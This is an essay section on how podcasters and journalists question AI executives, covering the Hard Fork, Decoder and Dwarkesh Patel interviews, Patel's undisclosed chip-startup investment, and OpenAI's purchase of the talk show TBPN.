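Hard Fork is a New York Times podcast hosted by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer. In June 2025 they interviewed Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, in front of nearly 700 people in San Francisco. Earlier that evening, Newton told the audience that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, and Roose said that the Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement.

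According to Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Altman and Lightcap walked on stage early, apparently to rattle the hosts. Altman then accused the Times of suing because it did not like user privacy. The Times wanted OpenAI to preserve users' chat logs, including deleted ones, while the case went on. Altman pressed Roose for a personal opinion of the suit until Roose asked whether Altman was trying to get him fired. Although the conflict of interest had been disclosed to listeners, it still took up the first minutes of the interview and put the journalists on the defensive.

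The hardest question on Hard Fork was about users whom chatbots had drawn into conspiracy theories or seemingly mystical experiences. "Can that be stopped?" the hosts asked. "Do you want it to stop?" Altman said that of course OpenAI did, and that it tried to cut such conversations off or suggest professional help. The hosts then asked why ChatGPT did not simply display a warning that the user was not talking to God. Altman said many such warnings were needed, but that OpenAI did not yet know how to make one get through to users close to psychosis.

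The follow-up led to a serious admission about a product with hundreds of millions of users. The hosts could then have asked how many people OpenAI believed were in that state, or what it would do about them in the meantime. Instead, the executives talked about people ChatGPT had helped, including a man in Costa Rica who said it had saved his marriage. Roose joked that a chatbot had once tried to break up his own marriage, and the conversation moved on to whether Altman's baby would have AI friends.

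The hosts also asked about Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs. Lightcap, an executive at a rival company, rejected it as Zitron had, saying "We have no evidence of this". The hosts countered that junior programmers had written to the show after losing their jobs. Altman conceded that there would be "real pain" but said that entry-level workers would probably do best of all, because they were the most fluent with the tools. Nobody asked him to support this claim, which is both disputed and convenient.

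Unlike Bode's imaginary reporter, Roose cited his guest's record on regulation. Altman had asked Congress for more regulation two years earlier but now wanted a light touch, with federal law overriding the states. He said that differing state laws would be a mess, and that he had become close to jaded about whether policymakers could keep up with the technology. He still wanted some rules for "really risky capabilities". Roose could have asked him to name a bill he would support, but the hosts moved on.

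The Hard Fork hosts had more than a dozen subjects to cover, including gossip about Zuckerberg's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff, which left little time for second follow-ups. Fridman had nearly two hours with Altman but asked fewer hard questions. Newton, however, could return to the Hard Fork answers in print. The executives had played down the threat from Zuckerberg, and Newton reported in that week's Platformer that Meta had since lured away at least four OpenAI researchers. He added that Meta's efforts would have been harder to dismiss if the hosts had known.

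### Suleyman on Decoder

Nilay Patel, not to be confused with Dwarkesh Patel, hosts Decoder for the technology site The Verge. In June 2026 he interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, and asked almost exactly the question that Zitron says nobody asks. The transcript is titled *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*.

Patel began by doubting that progress in programming would carry over to other work. He said that a computer can check whether code runs, but a judge does not check a legal brief that way. Suleyman answered that chat was hard to verify too, but AI had reached "basically human-level performance" in it. Patel interrupted to ask how he measured that. Suleyman said that many people were having long, meaningful conversations with AI, and that by most people's measures it had reached human level. Patel disagreed with almost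 all of this and asked again, "What are your measures?"

Suleyman then said that his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than what his chief of staff could produce, and that millions of people used chatbots for emotional support. Patel objected that summarising email and helping someone through a crisis were different tasks, and that he knew people who were good at making lists but bad at comforting others. Suleyman replied that hundreds of millions of people found such exchanges useful every day, though he allowed that "maybe we could quibble" over whether this technically amounted to human-level performance.

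By the end, a listener knows that Suleyman based his claim on his own experience and the number of users, and cited no test against people. The claim may still be right. Popularity is some evidence that people get something from a product, but they can get something from it even if claims about its abilities are false. Patel brought this out without leaked documents or special expertise, by noticing a phrase that sounded like a measurement and asking about it for a few minutes.

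Patel was less successful when he asked about Microsoft's decision to build its own frontier models. He asked Suleyman what the conversation with Nadella had been like, and Suleyman talked about slow-moving changes in the company. When Patel asked whether the budget had come through in a meeting or a text message, Suleyman gave only an approximate date. Even a persistent interviewer cannot make a guest describe a private meeting, and Ezra Klein had the same problem when he asked Buchanan about Andreessen's meeting.

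### Whether newsroom rules remove the need for access

Journalists need guests as much as Fridman does, and the critics say this affects their judgement. In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, Bode says most "access journalists" in technology treated the OpenAI board members who fired Altman in 2023 as cranks. If so, these journalists reached the same view that Fridman's listeners got from Altman himself, despite their newsrooms' rules.

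But hard questions do not seem to have driven guests away from these shows. Altman and Lightcap came to a Times event while the Times was suing their company. Altman emailed an apology that night for taking things too far, and Newton accepted it. Newton told readers of Platformer that less than two months later, after the rocky launch of GPT-5, he and nine other reporters had dinner with Altman and members of OpenAI's communications team. Suleyman returned to Decoder three months after the exchange about chat. In the introduction to that September 2026 episode, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, Patel said he wanted to ask whether the industry needed to slow down "before it kills us all".

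These examples include only guests who agreed to appear. An executive who dreads Decoder can go on a friendlier show, and listeners will never learn that he turned Patel down. Still, Altman and Suleyman returned to hosts who had criticised or contradicted them, which suggests that a host with the right audience can be tougher than Fridman and still get guests. The dinner was probably an attempt by OpenAI to repair its relations with the press, but it also gave ten reporters a chance to question Altman about a bad week.

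Newsroom rules help in other ways. Hosts disclose conflicts, Hard Fork has a fact-checker, and a reporter who misses something on stage can publish it later. The rules do much less to control where the money comes from. The Hard Fork episode with Altman opened with an advertisement for IBM's AI. Vox Media, then The Verge's owner, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. A host can disclose such a deal but usually cannot cancel it. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the journalist Samantha Cole said that turning to big technology companies to solve a money problem never goes well for journalism, and recalled how newsrooms had once switched to video to please Facebook.

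To address the access problem, Zitron tells reporters to ask Nadella the tough questions or else publish that Microsoft's press office would not let them. Newspapers already do a mild version of this when they write that a company declined to comment. An interview podcast would find this harder because it has no episode to put out if the guest stays away.

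## 2025 to 2026: Dwarkesh Patel's case for long interviews, and OpenAI's talk show

Dwarkesh Patel also depends on guests agreeing to appear. Yet in April 2026 he argued with Jensen Huang about a single subject for 37 minutes, and Huang said at the end that he had enjoyed the interview. Patel's podcast is a good place to check whether long interviews can test powerful people.

### A week of preparation

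In *How I prep for interviews*, an essay on the website of the fintech company Mercury, Patel (2026) says he spends about a week preparing for each episode. For a historian, he reads the books and jots down questions. AI is harder, because no textbook covers what the labs are doing now. He builds spreadsheets, reads papers, and sometimes programs an algorithm to check whether he understands it. Days into preparing to interview Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), he noticed that he couldn't explain how an external reward determines which of the system's internal settings to change.

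During the interview, Patel tries to get the guest to make a point so that he can push back on it or ask for clarification. He says he succeeds because vague answers bore him, so he asks questions specific enough to get concrete ones. This is close to what Zitron wants from reporters, though Patel also spends a week reading beforehand.

Patel was gloomier in a late-2025 note about the show's future. He said AI companies were becoming more secretive, so their best people couldn't explain their thinking openly. He also wrote that after some interviews he asked himself what he had actually learned. If he had learned little after a week of research and hours of conversation, he didn't see how the audience could have learned much. He planned to write more essays, partly to give guests views of his own to react to, and argued that nobody can see how good Roger Federer is when he is only hitting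 a ball against a wall.

In the same note, Patel says he thinks the labs have few real secrets and that their chief executives are only a couple of months ahead of a well-informed outsider. If he is right, hosts who lose access by annoying a chief executive lose less than they think, at least on the subject of where AI is going. This is less true of a company's finances or internal disputes, which outsiders often can't reconstruct.

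### Thirty-seven minutes on chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Huang, whose company sells these chips, thinks the restrictions are a mistake. When Patel interviewed him, Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company was withholding it from the public while others fixed their software. In *Jensen Huang*, Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Patel said he didn't know what he thought about selling chips to China, and that he liked to play devil's advocate.

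Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China already had plenty. He said China made 60% of the world's mainstream chips and had half the world's AI researchers. He thought the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

Patel granted that China could train such a model eventually. But he cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's computing power, because separate controls keep its factories from getting the machines that make the most advanced chips. He argued that even a month's lead gives American companies time to repair their software. Computing power also matters after training, since a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

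Huang said China had so much spare energy that it could simply connect more of its slower chips. Patel asked how many chips Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, had shipped. "A ton," Huang said. "Millions." When Patel objected that Huawei's older memory might move data almost ten times more slowly, Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company. His reply has some merit, because fast connections between chips can make up for some of each chip's weakness. But he never said how much, so a listener couldn't tell how much of the problem remained.

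Huang cared more about whose hardware the world's AI would run on. He said it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, released a model on Huawei's chips first. Developers would then design for Huawei, and its chips would spread to other countries along with Chinese models. Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, so developers don't seem to be stuck with one supplier. Huang said switching takes a lot of work. Patel then cited Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent products in China for years without locking customers in. Huang said computing platforms were harder to switch than cars, and complained about the "loser attitude" of assuming that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market anyway.

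By this point Patel and Huang were repeating their arguments, and Patel offered to change the subject. Huang told him, "You don't have to move on. I'm enjoying it," and the most useful part of the argument followed.

Patel said that two of Huang's claims seemed incompatible: that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were far better, and that China would do exactly the same things without Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that people with no better choice take the only one they have. Patel said that a better chip means more computing power, which means a better model. Huang first denied this, saying that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. Then he said that of course Nvidia would be sending China computing power, and asked, "So what?"

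That was a real concession, because Huang had started by saying that China already had all the computing power it needed for the danger Patel described. Now he said that sales would add to that power, but that the benefits to America were worth it. When Patel asked how it could be good for China to use Nvidia's hardware to find the flaws in American software first, Huang had also conceded that it would not be. "So let's not let it happen," he said, but he didn't explain how to stop it once China had the chips.

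Patel then asked Huang directly to set aside the benefits of sales and acknowledge their potential downside. Huang never answered yes or no, and instead described the potential downside of not selling, which was losing the world's second-largest market.

Patel also missed some chances to challenge Huang. Huang said that America had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, a much wider gap than Patel's own estimate and hard to reconcile with China having plenty. He also said that China's chips were roughly equal to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and later that the newer Blackwell generation was 50 times better than Hopper. Patel never put those two statements together, though that is hard to do in the middle of an argument. Huang could have answered that China has energy to spare, since he had earlier given the 50-times figure for energy efficiency.

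A writer has more time than an interviewer to examine what a guest says. Two weeks later, Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, asked why AI companies pay Nvidia's prices if cheap older chips do the job as well. He also noticed that Huang had described Chinese researchers as "limited in compute" while praising the algorithms they invent to get round that limit. Smith, an economics blogger, was not a neutral judge, because he had argued in January that the controls were working, but anyone can check the contradiction in the transcript.

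Huang had a better argument about the long run, though he spent much of his time insulting Patel's premises instead of developing it. He said the controls had sped up China's chip industry and forced its AI developers to build for domestic chips. If those chips become good enough to export, America could lose the customers and the leverage. Patel replied that the next few years are the dangerous ones. Neither man could show how long China would take to catch up. Huang ended up agreeing with Patel on the narrower point that more Nvidia chips would help China run powerful models sooner.

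ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* also said Patel won the debate, but questioned how much depends on Mythos. The newsletter argued that a new hacking tool loses its initial impact as its targets isolate their networks and switch to secure communications. That was a better objection to Patel's scenario than most of what Huang said.

### What other hosts asked Huang

By ChinaTalk's count, Huang had appeared on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the export controls began, and almost none of them really raised chips or China. The count is informal and comes without a list of episodes, and its author favours the controls and so would naturally notice when interviewers left them out. Huang's opinion was public, but the long interviews mostly lacked anyone to argue with him about it. When journalists asked him about the controls at the Computex trade show in Taiwan in May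 2025, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% under Biden, as Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) reported.

Fridman's *Jensen Huang* (2026) came out on 23 March, about three weeks before Patel's episode. In Fridman's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, the chapter on China opens with Fridman asking how the country has built so many "incredible world-class companies". Huang talks about education, competition between provinces, and engineers who share knowledge with their old schoolmates. His answer is interesting, but the question doesn't challenge him. Fridman then brings up Perplexity, an AI search company that Huang likes, and thanks Huang for releasing a model that people can use on it. Fridman lists Perplexity among the episode's sponsors. The chapter lasts about eight minutes, and Fridman doesn't ask about export controls in it.

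Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, did ask about chip controls in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). He let Huang argue against them and then said, "For the record, I agree with you." He added that America should restrict chip-making equipment instead, because chips are harder to track. Thompson at least told readers where he stood, and Huang gave them figures for judging his motives. Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion of inventory after Washington banned its H20 chip, and Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

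Thompson raised China again in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He described the danger that Chinese chips would lead to a rival to Nvidia's software and asked whether that was Huang's concern. Huang said it was. Thompson knows the industry, and both interviews explain Huang's position well, but neither explains why anyone supports the controls.

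ChinaTalk was angriest with John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who runs the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It complained that he had asked no direct question about export controls and had joked about his own stupidity. CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of their public conversation on 3 December 2025, shows that Hamre did better than that suggests. He brings up Huawei, Chinese subsidies, and the Biden administration's attempt to manage which countries could buy American chips. But he mostly supports Huang's points. When Huang warns that China will build its own chips and software and export them, Hamre adds that Americans will be "buyers, not sellers".

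Hamre also did not follow up on an important remark. Huang said that people sometimes claimed his chips were being smuggled, and that he "would love to see it", since a single system weighed two tons and a data centre needed enough of them to fill a football field. The audience laughed, and Hamre soon asked about robots. He was well placed to ask what Nvidia did to find out where its chips went.

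Fareed Zakaria, a television journalist, did ask Huang about the military, and Huang said China didn't need Nvidia's chips to build its armed forces. According to ChinaTalk, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware. The orders show that the military wants the chips, which isn't quite the same as needing them, but they would have made a good follow-up question.

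### Patel's other guests, and his investment

Huang doesn't run an AI lab, and Patel's best-known argument with a guest is not typical of him. Smith calls him one of the best interviewers in podcasting but says he rarely debates guests and usually tries to help them explain how they see the world. Patel also doesn't always press for more. When Huang told him that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years, Patel said that other guests had told him the opposite and that he didn't have the technical knowledge to decide who was right.

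Patel interviewed Dario Amodei on 13 February 2026, two months before Huang. Patel told Huang that he had argued against the export controls in that interview because Amodei supports them. He said he had asked why America and China couldn't both have "a country of geniuses in the datacenter", Amodei's phrase for a very powerful AI system. Taking the opposite side with each guest is good practice, because the host's own opinions then have less effect on who gets the hard questions. But it works only if Patel is equally persistent with both guests, and his remark to Huang shows only that he asked Amodei the question.

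Nor can a week's reading make a guest answer. The Nadella interview that Zitron mocked was one of Patel's.

Patel's financial interests are more awkward. In February 2026 MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips, raised $500 million to compete with Nvidia (Bloomberg, *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia*, 2026). MatX named Patel among the investors. Jane Street, a trading company and one of the two firms that led the round, also sponsored Patel's episode with Huang. The other sponsors were the coding company Cursor and the cloud company Crusoe, whose advertisement promoted its Nvidia chips.

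Patel (2026), in *Reiner Pope*, interviewed MatX's chief executive two weeks after the Huang episode. He disclosed his investment in MatX in the show notes and again aloud at the start, when he added that it had nothing to do with the podcast. The show notes for the Huang episode don't mention MatX, and it doesn't come up in the argument about China. Unless Patel mentioned his investment elsewhere in the conversation, listeners didn't learn that he owned part of an Nvidia competitor while he was questioning Huang about Nvidia's competitors.

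Patel's investment in MatX was closely related to the subject of the interview. He asked Huang about Google's rival chip, saying that its "big systolic array", a grid of simple calculating units, was perfect for the arithmetic AI mostly consists of, while Nvidia's more flexible chips used space for features AI didn't need. MatX's first chip also uses a systolic array. It was a good question, and plenty of engineers without shares in MatX would have asked it. It's harder to say which way, if any, the investment would push him on exports to China. Still, he should have put the same sentence in the notes for Huang's episode as he put in the notes for Pope's.

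### Companies that run their own shows

A company that dislikes all of this can produce its own show. In November 2025, The Guardian's *How big tech is creating its own friendly media bubble* (2025) described an interview with Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, on Sourcery, a YouTube show presented by the financial technology company Brex. In the article's opening passage, which the blog Climateer Investing (2025) reprinted, a montage of Karp and American flags plays to a remix of AC/DC, and Karp then takes a friendly walk through the office. Nobody asks him about Palantir's work for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

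The industry's defence of this appears in *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (Srinivasan and Torenberg, 2025), a conversation published by Andreessen Horowitz. It argues that newspapers turned to clickbait and hostile coverage of technology after their business model collapsed, so companies have to reach the public directly. The complaint has some truth in it, and Patel's success suggests that many people want longer and more technical conversations than newspapers print. But a company can hardly claim to be correcting somebody else's bias when it chooses both the host and the guest.

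### OpenAI buys TBPN

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former investors and entrepreneurs who cover technology news in the style of a sports broadcast. Black (2026) reports in *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?* that they ring a gong when a guest's company has raised money. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Altman had all appeared on the show.

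The show's value lies in who watches it. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in a message that OpenAI (2026) published that many of them already watched it. OpenAI can't have bought the show for the money. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, the show had expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, while OpenAI had just raised $122 billion. OpenAI also planned to wind the advertising down.

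Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Coogan said that nobody could approve their remarks in advance because they were live. That's a fair point about censorship, but the hosts could still censor themselves because OpenAI employs them.

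The rest of Simo's message makes the promise harder to rely on. TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job includes winning over governments and the public. Simo also wanted to use the hosts' talent for marketing "outside of the show", so the same two people would question OpenAI's executives and help promote the company. The show had been profitable and had no outside investors, but without advertising the hosts would lose the income that had made them independent. Coogan also told viewers that he had known Altman for about 13 years and that Altman had invested in his first company.

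Critics doubted that the show had much independence to lose. The Nation (2026) quoted Patrick Redford of the website Defector, who thought it already cheered rich technology executives so devotedly that it was "indistinguishable from marketing". The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, said the show's clips looked like the business channel CNBC without the confrontations. Pigman reported for AFP that Coogan and Hays say they aren't journalists, a defence Fridman also uses. Hays said they had been critical of the industry at times, but he described joining OpenAI as moving "from commentary to real impact" on how people understand AI.

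OpenAI's ownership of TBPN is at least public, so a viewer who hears Coogan praise a new OpenAI model can discount the praise, while a listener to a friendly independent podcast may not know that the host and guest are close. Viewers can't as easily correct for what the show leaves out. Its coverage of a lawsuit against OpenAI, or of a rival model that beats OpenAI's, would therefore test the promise better than another interview with Altman. The guest list would also be a better test, because Axios doubted that OpenAI's competitors would still come. If they stay away, TBPN's audience will hear less from the people with the most reason to contradict its owner.
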